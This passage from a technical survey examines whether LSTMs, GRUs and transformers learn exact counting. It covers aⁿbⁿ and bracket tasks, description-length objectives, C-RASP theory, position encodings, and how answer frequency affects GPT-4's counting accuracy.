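A lookup table with entries up to 100 would have failed at 101. When the researchers plotted the cell state for 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, it rose and then fell. So this LSTM did learn to count, but inexactly. They attribute the error to gates that are not fully open, and give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b. After 98 a's, such a cell needs 99 b's to return to zero. The trained network made the same kind of error, but at a larger n, so its steps must have been more closely matched.

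The GRU made errors within its training range. It accepted strings with one b too many once n passed 38, and with two too many once n passed 97. Training frequency may have contributed. The incorrect strings in the training data had independently chosen numbers of a's and b's. If every number was equally likely, only about one incorrect string in a hundred had exactly one b too many, so accepting those strings added little to a network's training error. But the LSTM learned from the same kind of data without making these errors, which suggests the GRU's design was a cause.

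A year later, *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reported results that looked much better. Its LSTMs trained on strings of 2 to 50 brackets of one kind. Nine of the ten trained networks then made no errors on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 brackets, and the tenth made one. The paper concludes that LSTMs can count without bound, but its longest test strings were only twice as long as the longest in training, which is weak support for that conclusion.

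El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, used the same kind of training data and added 100 test strings of 1,000 brackets. Only one network, a ReLU network, processed any of these strings without an error, and it did so for 4% of them. The first error came on average at bracket 917 for the ten LSTMs, 872 for the ReLU networks and 473 for the GRUs.

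The figure of 917 overstates how accurately the LSTMs count. These networks only have to report whether any bracket is still open, so a count of 290 that should be 300 causes no output error until nearly all the brackets have closed. The researchers also tried 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, which is aⁿbⁿ with n = 500. Most LSTMs reached zero slightly too early, as they would if a forget gate just below 1 gradually shrank the count. The GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began.

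Longer training was not a practical fix. LSTMs with a lower validation loss tended to get further through the 1,000-bracket strings before failing, but the loss fell more and more slowly, and no LSTM in the study handled any of those strings correctly.

The same group then worked out exactly what counting demands of the simplest possible network. In El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, the state is a single number h. It becomes U × h + a after an opening bracket and U × h + b after a closing one, and it should be 0 only when the two kinds of bracket are equal in number. Three short strings are almost enough to fix the weights:

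- `()` leaves h at Ua + b, so b must equal −Ua.
- `(())` then leaves h at Ua(U² − 1), so U must be 1 or −1. (If U were 0, b would be 0 as well, and a lone `)` would count as balanced.)
- `((` rules out −1, because h would return to 0 with two brackets open.

So U must be exactly 1 and b exactly −a. The researchers trained these networks on strings of 2, 4 or 8 brackets. The weights came closer to these values as the training strings got longer, but did not reach them. On the task of saying whether a string has more opening than closing brackets, one set of networks had 100% accuracy at the training length of 8 and averaged 92.7% at length 50. Slightly wrong weights still give correct answers on short strings, so training on short strings does little to correct the remaining error.

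### What a long string is worth in training

How little reason is easy to calculate when the training distribution is known. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, generate strings by starting at n = 1 and then repeatedly either stopping, with probability 0.3, or adding one more a and one more b. A string gets past n = k only if the process continues k times, so

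P(n > k) = 0.7ᵏ

Suppose a network predicts perfectly up to k but makes one bad prediction on every longer string, and each bad prediction adds about 4.6 to the loss, as in the earlier bracket example.

| k | Share of strings with n above k | About one string in | Average added loss per string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 6 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 35 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.08% | 1,250 | 0.0037 |
| 30 | 0.002% | 44,000 | 0.0001 |
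| 50 | 0.000002% | 56 million | 0.00000008 |

Even a perfect model has an average loss of about 2.04 per string, because it can't predict when the a's will stop. Failing on every string with more than 20 a's raises that loss by less than 0.2%. A training set of 1,000 strings has about a 45% chance of containing no string that long, in which case the failure adds nothing to the training loss.

A network can lower its training loss more by fitting chance patterns in the training sample, such as a few too many strings with n = 4, than by handling long strings correctly. Abudy and colleagues searched for networks with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that improve the score. With only a loose cap on complexity, the winning network's loss was 2.8% below that of an exact counter on the training strings and 13% above the optimum on the test strings. That 2.8% reduction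 is about fifteen times the increase in loss from failing on every string with n above 20.

### Charging for the length of the description

Lan and colleagues argue from results like these that the training objective is at fault, and that a better search for its minimum would not help. Their strings follow the same distribution, except that n can also be 0, which lowers the share of strings with n above 20 to 0.7²¹, or about 0.06%. They trained LSTMs with 3,360 combinations of settings and picked the network with the lowest loss on validation strings.

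The longest string in the network's training set had n = 21. The network was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to end strings one b early. This may be related to the validation strings stopping at n = 71, although the longest of them carried very little weight. With this distribution, a string with n of 73 or more turns up about once in 200 billion draws.

The hand-built exact counter and this network had the same training loss to three digits, 0.358 per symbol. Another network, trained without early stopping, had a lower loss of 0.357 but did worse on long strings. If a flawed counter can have a lower loss than an exact one, a search that perfectly minimised the loss would not return the exact counter.

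The usual way to reduce overfitting is to penalise large weights, by either their absolute values (L1) or their squares (L2). Here the penalty makes the problem worse, because the exact counter needs large weights to hold its gates open. With the mildest L1 penalty in the study, the total loss was about 250 near the exact counter and 17 near the trained network.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir propose minimising the description length instead:

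total = bits needed to describe the network + bits needed to describe the data using the network

The second term is the ordinary loss, summed over the data and expressed in bits. The first is the total number of bits needed to write the weights as fractions, counting each one's sign, numerator and denominator. In this code, 2/5 takes 13 bits, while 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, takes 57, so a small weight can take many bits if its fraction has a large numerator and denominator. The exact counter consists mostly of zeros and a few simple numbers, and its total is about 3,920 bits. The lowest total near the trained network is about 5,880. Both describe the data equally well, so nearly all of the difference comes from the trained network's weights, which take more bits to write.

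Wang and Murfet's formula also weighs accuracy against complexity, but here the charge for complexity is part of the training objective itself.

The argument is incomplete because nobody can check every possible LSTM. The comparison covers only the neighbourhoods of a few networks, and some flawed network elsewhere might have an even shorter description. Abudy and colleagues also tested the claim by starting ordinary gradient training from the weights of an exact network. The weights drifted away with every standard objective they tried, but on aⁿbⁿ the gap between the test loss and the optimum grew only from 0.1% to between 0.2% and 0.5%. The test loss weights each string by its probability, so long strings affect it almost as little as they affect training. The small gap is therefore little evidence of how well the networks still counted at n = 500.

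Description length is also hard to minimise with gradient training, because it jumps when a weight changes from 0.4 to 0.4001, leaving no smooth slope to follow. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already trained networks to minimise description length, and found some small enough for them to prove correct on aⁿbⁿ for any n. Those networks have the general rule by the definition used here.

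### Designs that reach much longer inputs

In 2025 and 2026 several groups changed the network or its memory instead of the objective. The smallest departure from the LSTM is its successor, xLSTM. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, compared xLSTM with Mamba-2. They expected Mamba-2 to count badly because it ties keeping information to adding it, much as a GRU does. After training on aⁿbⁿ at length 128, Mamba-2 fell from 100% accuracy at that length to 24.1% at length 2,048. The version of xLSTM that counted best scored 89.2% at the longer length, which is still well short of exact counting. The two designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gates.

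Networks can do better when the count has an upper limit. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) trained a network on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 41 to 500. The network merges neighbouring symbols in pairs, then repeats this on the results until one remains, which takes nine rounds for 500 symbols. They also encouraged it to learn merges that give the same result however the symbols are grouped, as addition does. It was perfect on 18 of 21 tasks, all of which need only a fixed number of memory states.

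The three exceptions were bracket strings with nesting limits of 6, 8 and 12. Accuracy at a limit of 12 was 96.0%, compared with 82.1% for an LSTM. Pert and colleagues suspected that strings of 40 symbols did not contain enough of the possible combinations, and training on longer strings raised all three scores to at least 99.9%. This is consistent with the limited training range having caused the errors, though a network that can count only up to a fixed limit is not counting in the full sense.

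The most extreme results come from storing the growing quantity outside the network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) gave a small network a grid of cells that expands as needed. At each step the network reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. It learned binary addition from just 25 worked examples, with numbers of at most three digits, and went on to add 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. Some of those sums take about 50 million steps, all of which must be correct.

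A GRU did this as well as the researchers' own design. A GRU cannot count without limit, but this no longer mattered because the grid held the digits and the GRU only had to choose the next action. It also had much more help than an LSTM gets from aⁿbⁿ strings, since each worked example showed every action.

Even so, the training examples were also consistent with wrong procedures. Papazov and colleagues constructed some that handle every sum of up to three digits perfectly but stop too early on longer ones. Their larger networks were big enough to implement such a procedure, yet five of the six configurations in each set of larger networks reached the test limit. It is not known why training favoured the general rule. One likely reason is that the network picks the highest-scoring action, so a small error in the scores usually doesn't change the action, whereas a small error in an LSTM's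 cell stays in the count. The networks' success also limits what follows from Lan, Chemla and Katzir's argument, because it shows that ordinary gradient training can find a rule that keeps working on longer inputs when the network has a suitable memory.

He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, directly tested whether exact steps help. Their network reverses strings using counters that cycle like the hands of a clock. It moves the counters but cannot read their values. It can only look up what it recorded when a counter was last in the same position. With this design, reversal involves just eight situations, all of which occur in strings of up to length 2, so longer strings add no new ones.

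The researchers trained the network on strings of at most five symbols and then swapped in larger cycles, after which it reversed a million symbols without an error. They retrained it on strings of up to 40 symbols with blurred counters, which mixed in records from nearby positions. It still fitted the training lengths, but at length 500 its accuracy fell to between 48% and 71% on every task that required looking back.

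Networks with exact counters could still learn the wrong rule. On binary addition, networks trained on sums of up to ten symbols learned a rule that matched addition on those sums but made errors on longer ones. Training on sums of up to twenty symbols almost eliminated these errors.

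## Transformers trained from scratch to count

An LSTM can count by adding one to a cell at every step. A transformer has no such running state, and its attention heads only take averages, so it has to compute a count from a proportion or from the tokens' positions.

### From an average to a count

An attention head gives each of the n tokens a weight w. The weights are positive and add up to 1. If token j contributes the value vⱼ, then

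head's output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) uses doubled sequences to show that a layer without position information can't count when the length varies. Suppose each a contributes 1, every other token contributes 0, and the attention head weights all tokens equally. With k a's among n tokens, the output is k/n, which is 1/3 for both `abb` and `abbabb`, even though the second has twice as many a's. Such a layer can still answer questions about proportions, such as whether more than half of the tokens are a's.

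To get from k/n to k, the network needs n. One source is a single marked token, such as the marker that begins a text. If only that token contributes 1, equal attention gives 1/n, and later parts of the network must turn this back into n. The difficulty is that neighbouring lengths give almost the same value:

1/n − 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n(n + 1)) ≈ 1/n²

The gap between 1/n and 1/(n + 1) is about 0.009 at length 10, 0.0001 at length 100, and 0.000001 at length 1,000. Making the text ten times longer makes the gap about a hundred times smaller. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training language models, 1/300 and 1/301 round to the same number. An LSTM's cell doesn't have this problem, because each item changes it by the same amount however many came before.

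A transformer can also get the count from token positions. If every token in a text is an a, the position of the last one is the count, so a model with position information doesn't need to add anything up.

### What a transformer can represent

Yehudai and colleagues worked out when a transformer with one layer and one attention head can count how many times the last token in a sequence appears in it. This depends on m, the number of different tokens, and d, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.

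If the embedding dimension d is at least the vocabulary size m, each token type can have its own coordinate. Attending equally to every position produces a histogram of the whole sequence, and a feed-forward network of width d can pick out the right entry. If d is smaller than m, token types have to share coordinates and interfere with each other. Once m is at least 2d, the histogram method's error on some inputs grows at least as fast as the square root of the sequence length.

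When d is small, a head can instead attend only to tokens that match the last one. If there are three, including the last token itself, each gets a weight of 1/3. Only the last token carries a mark, so the mark appears in the head's output with a weight of 1/3, which the feed-forward network converts to 3. To do this, the network must approximate 1/x with straight line segments. Yehudai and colleagues prove that its width must grow in proportion to the sequence length, so no transformer of fixed size can count this way in arbitrarily long texts.

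They also trained small transformers with d of 16, 32 or 64 on sequences of 50 to 200 tokens. The error rose as the vocabulary grew, until the networks did no better than guessing the average count. Increasing d or adding layers and heads delayed this but didn't prevent it. The theory has a sharp threshold at d = m, but performance in the experiments declined steadily.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* proves, however, that transformers can in principle express any combination of polynomial inequalities between token counts, such as whether the square of the number of a's exceeds the number of b's. In *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) found that small transformers can use two qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task, counting every item in a sequence.

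### What training finds

Training may not find suitable weights even when they provably exist. Parity is the standard example. In 2022, researchers hand-built a transformer that computes parity exactly, but ordinary training failed to find such a solution.

*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (Zhu and Chiang, 2026) measures the difference using the probability that a one-layer transformer answers every input of length n correctly when each of its weights is picked at random from a fixed range. The table shows how this probability changes with n. It also shows the accuracy of trained networks at about ten times the longest training length, which was 51. Guessing would score 50%.

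| Task | Probability of an exact solution | Accuracy at about 10× training length |
|---|---|---|
| Is the first symbol a 1? | Stays constant | 100% |
| Are more than half the symbols 1s? | Falls as 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| Which symbol is at position k? | Falls as 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | Zero for all but short inputs | Not trained |

In the majority task, the answer changes between two neighbouring counts, whose proportions differ by only 1/n. The network has to place its dividing line inside this gap, which shrinks as the string gets longer. In parity, the answer changes at every count. Each unit in the feed-forward network can bend the output once, so a network with eight units can't produce enough changes for strings of ten or more symbols.

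The measure is only a rough guide to training results. When Zhu and Chiang gave the majority network information about positions, the probability of an exact solution fell much faster with length, but the trained networks did slightly better, at 87.5%. The analysis also covers only one layer, while most transformers have many.

### RASP-L and C-RASP

Another way to predict what a transformer will learn is to measure how simple the solution is for a transformer to implement. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) do this in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* with RASP-L, a programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them.

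Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data. Such a program exists for finding the most frequent letter in a sequence. Transformers trained on this task with sequences of at most 10 letters, from an alphabet of 52, still had a median accuracy of 50% at length 60. The researchers could not find such a program for parity, and transformers trained on parity did no better than chance on strings just five symbols longer than those in training.

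Their opening example, which they call counting, is weaker evidence. The model sees two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and must write 2, 3, 4, 5. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it was almost perfect on sequences of 100. But Chang and Bisk (2025) point out in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* that a model can do this by knowing which number comes next and when to stop. It never has to match a number to a quantity of things.

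*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) disputes the idea that a task is easy to learn if a short program can solve it. It argues that a large transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations together chaotically, so training may not find the simple one.

RASP-L also lacked a complete formal definition, which made it hard to prove that a task has no program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, addressed this with an extended version of C-RASP, a language built around counting. A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far have some property, add and subtract counts, and compare them. This is enough to check whether brackets of one kind are balanced:

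1. At each position, count the opening brackets so far.
2. Count the closing brackets so far.
3. Mark the position if the second count is larger.
4. At the end, accept the string if no position has a mark and the two counts are equal.

The program doesn't depend on the length of the string, so the theory predicts that transformers can generalise on this task. Huang and colleagues prove that parity has no C-RASP program. The one exception is when every symbol in the string is an a. In that case, a program that can use whether each position is odd or even can get the answer from the last position instead of counting.

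They also prove that an idealised learner will generalise to longer strings on any task with a C-RASP program. This learner fits every string up to half its maximum length perfectly, and among the networks that do so it picks one of the simplest by a particular measure. If the maximum length is large enough, the chosen network is correct on all strings up to that length. The theorem doesn't specify how large is enough, and real training uses only a sample of strings and may not find one of the simplest networks.

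The predictions nevertheless held up in experiments. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 simple artificial languages and tested them on strings of up to 150. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the four that don't. However, the researchers chose the size and settings of each network partly by its performance on lengths between 50 and 100, so only the results from 101 to 150 test the networks on lengths that played no part in that choice.

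*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains why a transformer can represent a task outside C-RASP and still fail to generalise on it. For such a task, longer inputs need a larger network or larger weights. Training on short inputs does not encourage either, particularly if it tends to find simpler solutions.

### Untrained positions as a rival explanation

A transformer that fails on longer inputs may have learned a table that stops at the training length, or it may have a sound procedure that breaks down for an unrelated reason. Many transformers learn a separate list of numbers for each position and add it to the token at that position. If no training text is longer than 50 tokens, training never adjusts the list for position 51, so even a network that counts correctly would receive meaningless numbers there. Yehudai and colleagues trained networks on 50 tokens and saw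 the error rise sharply as soon as the test sequences were longer, but either explanation could account for that result.

The usual control is to shift the positions during training. A sequence of 50 tokens might occupy positions 1 to 50 in one example and 73 to 122 in the next, so the model trains on every position even though no sequence is longer than 50. Zhou and colleagues get a similar effect by packing several examples into one text and shifting it. Chang and Bisk also tried numbering the tokens with random gaps, but this worked much worse than shifting.

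Shifting leaves some differences between short and long inputs. In a sequence of 100 tokens, the first and last are 99 positions apart, and a network trained on 50-token sequences has never had to relate positions that far apart. Huang and colleagues deal with this in their theory by penalising attention between distant positions, which ordinary training doesn't do explicitly.

A different control keeps the length fixed and changes only the count. Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning And Natural Language Length Extrapolation*, trained a standard transformer on parity, using strings of up to 40 symbols in which 0 and 1 were equally likely. They then tested it on strings of 40 symbols with different shares of 1s:

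| Share of 1s | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.4% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 97.8% | 77.2% |

The transformer had trained on strings of the same length as these, so untrained positions can't explain the drop at 90%. A string with 90% 1s contains 36 of them on average, and a random string of 40 symbols has 36 or more only about once in 11 million. The transformer made few errors on low counts, presumably because they are common in shorter training strings. Chi and colleagues conclude that it adds up the 1s and then relies on having seen the total before. This is unusually direct evidence that models make errors on a quantity because it was rare in training.

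The same experiment also shows that rarity doesn't explain all the failures. On strings of 41 to 500 symbols, the transformer scored about 50% whatever the share of 1s. When that share was 10%, most of these strings had 40 or fewer 1s, so their totals were within the training range. Something about the length itself must have caused those failures, whether it was the new positions or the fact that the same count made up a smaller proportion of the string.

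### Chang and Bisk's counting tasks

Chang and Bisk tried to separate three things that can be new in a long sequence: the positions, the number words in the answer, and the quantities. By their definition, a model that counts can infer that if 50 items go with the word "50", one more item goes with the next word. They trained transformers with one, two or four layers to write the running count after every token, with each number as a single token. All the training sequences had the same length, but the models had to answer at every position, so they were also trained on every smaller count.

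The tasks differ in what the network has seen before the test:

- **Number list.** The network counts a's and separately learns the order of the number words, including those for quantities it has not met.
- **Helper token.** It sees b's in large quantities but a's only in small ones, and then has to count more a's.
- **Shifted start.** Each sequence begins with a number. After 20, for example, the network must write 21, 22, 23 and so on as the a's go by. It sees all the number words, but never more than 50 tokens, and the test goes up to 100.
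- **Modular.** The count starts again after every ten tokens, so there are no new number words.
- **Selective.** Ten kinds of token appear in mixed order, and the network keeps a separate count of each. The test sequences are longer, but no count goes above ten.

One further variant combined the helper token with the shifted start. Another combined selective and modular counting, so each kind of token had its own count that started again after four.

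The researchers compared five ways of handling token positions. The first gives the network no position information, the second adds fixed sine waves to each token, the third adds a learned vector for each position, and the fourth encodes the position as a single number. The fifth, rotary encoding, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on their positions, so attention responds to the distance between tokens. All the experiments shifted the positions.

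The table gives the accuracy of four-layer transformers on the part of each test sequence beyond the training length. The first figure is the best of five training runs, and the second is the median, where Chang and Bisk report it.

| Task | None | Sine | Learned | Rotary | Single number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helper token | 100 / 100 | 72 / 60 | 69 / 68 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 66 |
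| Helper token + shifted start | 100 / 100 | 96 / 84 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 85 |
| Shifted start | 46 / 39 | 49 / 37 | 52 / 27 | 99 / 97 | 84 / 31 |
| Modular | 12 / 12 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 12 / 12 | 12 / 10 |
| Selective | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 48 | 98 / 95 |
| Selective + modular | 92 / 91 | 98 / 70 | 97 / 95 | 40 / 39 | 55 / 50 |

These figures show the transformers at their best, because Chang and Bisk tested each network repeatedly during training and kept the result from when it generalised most successfully.

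No encoding did well on every task. Knowing the order of the number words didn't help at all, even though the networks recited it perfectly. Four of the five encodings worked well for selective counting, so longer sequences and distant tokens are not an obstacle as long as the counts stay familiar. Only the number-list and shifted-start tasks require larger counts than the network has seen for any kind of token. Every network failed the number-list task, and only rotary encoding handled the shifted-start task reliably.

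The rotary network succeeded when the test sequences were twice as long as the training sequences, but it too failed when they were four times as long. Chang and Bisk know of no solution to the shifted-start task that a transformer could learn and that would work at every length. They suspect that the larger counts are the main barrier, more than the new positions or new words.

Every token in the modular task is an a, and the networks that succeeded found the first token and subtracted its position from the current position instead of counting. Without position information, or with rotary encoding, the networks couldn't learn even the training sequences, because an average of identical tokens is the same however many there are. Adding a distinct token at the start fixed this for the training lengths, but accuracy on longer sequences never exceeded 42%.

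One-layer LSTMs scored 100% on every task Chang and Bisk gave them, including shifted start. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the transformer's design rather than the data.

This result is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that transformers generalise on counting tasks, because the tasks use the count differently. Checking brackets or finding a majority only requires comparing counts, and the same few comparisons work for inputs of any length. Naming the exact count requires a different answer for every number, so a C-RASP program would need more comparisons as the counts get larger.

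### Counting up to a limit, and parity

Parity with an upper limit makes this difference visible. Suppose a string counts as correct if its number of a's is even and at most 2k. Unlike full parity, this task has a C-RASP program, so transformers should generalise on it, but in practice they often don't. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain the conflict by the length of the program:

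number of a's = 0, or 2, or 4, …, or 2k

This program is a lookup table. Zetzsche and colleagues prove that in the two simpler versions of C-RASP they study, any program for the task must grow in proportion to k. A program that checks whether there are more than k a's needs only one comparison and about log k digits to write down k. The researchers also show that the number of training examples sufficient for generalisation grows at most exponentially with the length of the program. This limit is polynomial in k for the simple check but could be exponential in k for bounded parity. Because it is an upper limit, it doesn't prove that bounded parity needs that many examples.

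To test the idea, they trained four-layer transformers with k between 2 and 64. The table shows the accuracy on strings two to three times as long as the longest in training.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| More than k a's | At least 93.8% for every k |
| More than k a's, and more a's than b's | At least 96.8% for every k |
| Even number of a's, at most 2k | 93.1% at k = 4, 84.2% at k = 8, 74.2% at k = 64 |

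The successes show less about counting than they seem to, because a network can check for more than k a's without telling apart numbers above k. The parity scores are also hard to interpret. Going by the paper's sampling procedure, a rule based only on the upper limit would score about 97% on the longest strings at k = 8, so the network's 84.2% is no evidence that it was still tracking parity. At k = 32, the training strings had at most 50 symbols, so none could reach the limit of 64 a's.

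*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether a regular language (one that a machine with a fixed number of memory states can recognise) has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, accuracy collapsed beyond the training length for languages without such a program. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) found that on some simple tasks, error levels off as test inputs get longer, and training on longer inputs lowers that level. But Zetzsche and colleagues cite a proof that for C-RASP as a whole, no general method can calculate how long the training strings have to be.

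Transformers can learn parity if they can take more steps for longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues labelled the positions and had the transformer write down after each 1 whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. Most runs trained on strings of more than 35 symbols then got strings of 50 right. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that repeating the same layers more times for longer problems improves generalisation on parity and similar tasks. Chi and colleagues' modified transformer also reuses its layers, combining neighbouring symbols in pairs until one result remains. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, it made no parity errors on test strings of up to 500.

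## Counting the items in a list, and the frequency of the answer

Chi and colleagues could link their transformer's errors to rare totals because they had generated its training strings themselves. Outsiders can't look up how many 29-item lists a commercial language model trained on, but they can measure how often the number 29 appears in public web text. They can then test whether the model counts lists more accurately when the correct answer is a common number.

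McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran this check on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. Counting was one of the paper's eleven tasks. They argue that training on next-token prediction still affects a model's answers on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. One of their predictions concerns output probability, which is how likely an answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. For a count, they estimated this from how often the number appears in C4, a large public collection of web text.

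### Lists of 1 to 100 items

The lists came in two versions, one repeating a single character and the other using a different word for each item. For each version, the researchers made 30 lists of every length from 1 to 100, or 3,000 lists, and asked the models for the count without intermediate steps. They then compared the accuracy at each length with the size of the correct number and with how often that number appears in the first billion words of C4.

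The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Accuracy rises with frequency and falls with magnitude, but the table omits the signs to make the strengths easy to compare.

| Model and task | Correlation with frequency | Correlation with magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, words | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4, words | 0.84 | 0.70 |
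| GPT-3.5, characters | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4, characters | 0.88 | 0.76 |

A number's frequency predicted accuracy better than its magnitude did in all four cases, though only slightly better for GPT-3.5 counting characters. Small numbers tend to be common, so the two measures overlap. To separate their effects, McCoy and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted whether each answer was right from magnitude, output probability and the frequency of the listed items. Output probability had a clear effect in all four cases, while magnitude had a clear effect for characters but not for words.

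Accuracy can differ greatly between neighbouring numbers. GPT-4 counted letters correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, according to Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. A procedure that adds one for each item has to pass through 29 to reach 30, so it could hardly be this much more accurate at 30.

### Frequent numbers and their neighbours

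A single pair could be a fluke, so McCoy and colleagues also ran a matched test that varied frequency while holding average magnitude constant:

1. Find every number n from 1 to 100 that is at least twice as frequent as the numbers one or two places away.
2. Label n as high-probability, and n − 2, n − 1, n + 1 and n + 2 as low-probability.
3. Test the model on 100 lists of length n and 25 lists of each neighbouring length.
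4. Compare the accuracy of the two groups.

For n = 30, the neighbours are 28, 29, 31 and 32, and their average is also 30. The two groups therefore each contain 100 lists, with the same average length. Both models did much better on the high-probability numbers, whether they were counting words or characters, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. A steady decline in accuracy with length would not explain this, because the easier lists of 28 and 29 would roughly make up for the harder lists of 31 and 32, giving the groups about the same score.

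The test rules out magnitude as the whole explanation, but it doesn't separate frequency from roundness. Most numbers that are much more common than their neighbours are round, and people often use round numbers as estimates. A model without a reliable count might write 30 because 30 is common, or because its training text contains many counts that people rounded to 30. Common numbers that aren't round, such as 12 or 24, would be a better test of frequency, but there are few of them.

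A high score at 30 is also weak evidence that GPT-4 could count to 30. In one example from the paper, it answered 30 for both a list of 30 letters and a list of 29. A model that answered 30 for every list of 26 to 34 letters would score 100% at 30 and 0% at the other eight lengths. GPT-4's 57% average over lengths 29 and 30 is therefore a better guide to its counting than its 97% at 30.

### How a common answer can displace the right one

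McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer, given a list, is proportional to two quantities multiplied together:

P(answer | list) ∝ P(list | answer) × P(answer)

The likelihood measures how well an answer fits the list, and the prior here is the output probability. A perfect counter gives every wrong answer a likelihood of zero, so the prior makes no difference. If the evidence is uncertain, several answers have a nonzero likelihood, and the prior helps determine which one is chosen.

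Suppose a model looks at a list of 29 letters and its evidence points to 29, but not decisively. Suppose also that 30 is five times as common in text as each of the numbers around it. The figures here are invented:

| Answer | Likelihood | Relative frequency | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 3% |
| 28 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 11% |
| 29 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 28% |
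| 30 | 0.20 | 5 | 1.00 | 56% |
| 31 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 3% |

When the list has 29 letters, the evidence favours 29 over 30 by a factor of 2.5, but the prior favours 30 by a factor of 5, so the model answers 30. When the list has 30 letters and the evidence is equally uncertain, the model assigns 30 a probability of 83%. The model is more accurate on the list of 30 because of the prior, not because it is better at telling 30 from neighbouring numbers.

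Better evidence removes the error even if the prior stays the same. If the likelihood is 0.90 for the right answer, 29, and 0.05 for each number next to it, the product is 0.90 for 29 and 0.25 for 30. The account therefore predicts that frequency effects will shrink as models get better at counting and will appear mainly where a model still makes mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues argue that next-token prediction rewards a language model for behaving roughly as if it multiplied a likelihood by a prior, but they don't claim that it literally does so.

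The same reasoning suggests that the frequency of the items should matter less than the frequency of the answer, since counting apples doesn't require knowledge of apples. To test this, the researchers replaced letters with emojis, which are rarer in text, and common words with rarer ones. GPT-3.5 did better with letters than with emojis, as one would expect if familiar items were easier to count, but GPT-4 did slightly better with emojis. With words, GPT-4 did slightly better on the common ones and GPT-3.5 did slightly better on the rare ones.

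All the differences were very small except GPT-3.5's difference between letters and emojis. By contrast, GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures but only 23% of the least mentioned, because a birthday is a fact that has to be in the model's training data. The frequency of the numbers in a question can also make a large difference in arithmetic.

### Retests on later models

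*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the paper, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 to the word-counting test. For many of the models, accuracy spiked at multiples of ten. Frequency predicted accuracy better than magnitude did for every model except Llama 3. For Claude 3, accuracy had a correlation of 0.85 with frequency and 0.66 with magnitude.

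OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The intermediate steps it writes should give it more reliable evidence about the correct answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested it within weeks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), but they left out the tasks that needed many examples because o1 was expensive to run. They did not test counting, so the follow-up doesn't show whether o1 still tended to answer 30 rather than 29.

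Output probability still affected o1's performance on the four tasks used to test for it. When o1 decoded a simple cipher, its accuracy was 92% on messages with the most probable wording and 47% on those with the least probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the right answer was improbable.

Other tests in the same paper compared common and rare versions of a task, such as sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. At first o1 did about equally well on both. When the researchers made the sorting harder by using only words that began with *i*, o1 did better on the common version. A test that is too easy can therefore hide a frequency effect. To retest counting on a strong model, researchers would need lists long enough to produce errors, or they could compare how much reasoning the model uses for 29 items and for 30.

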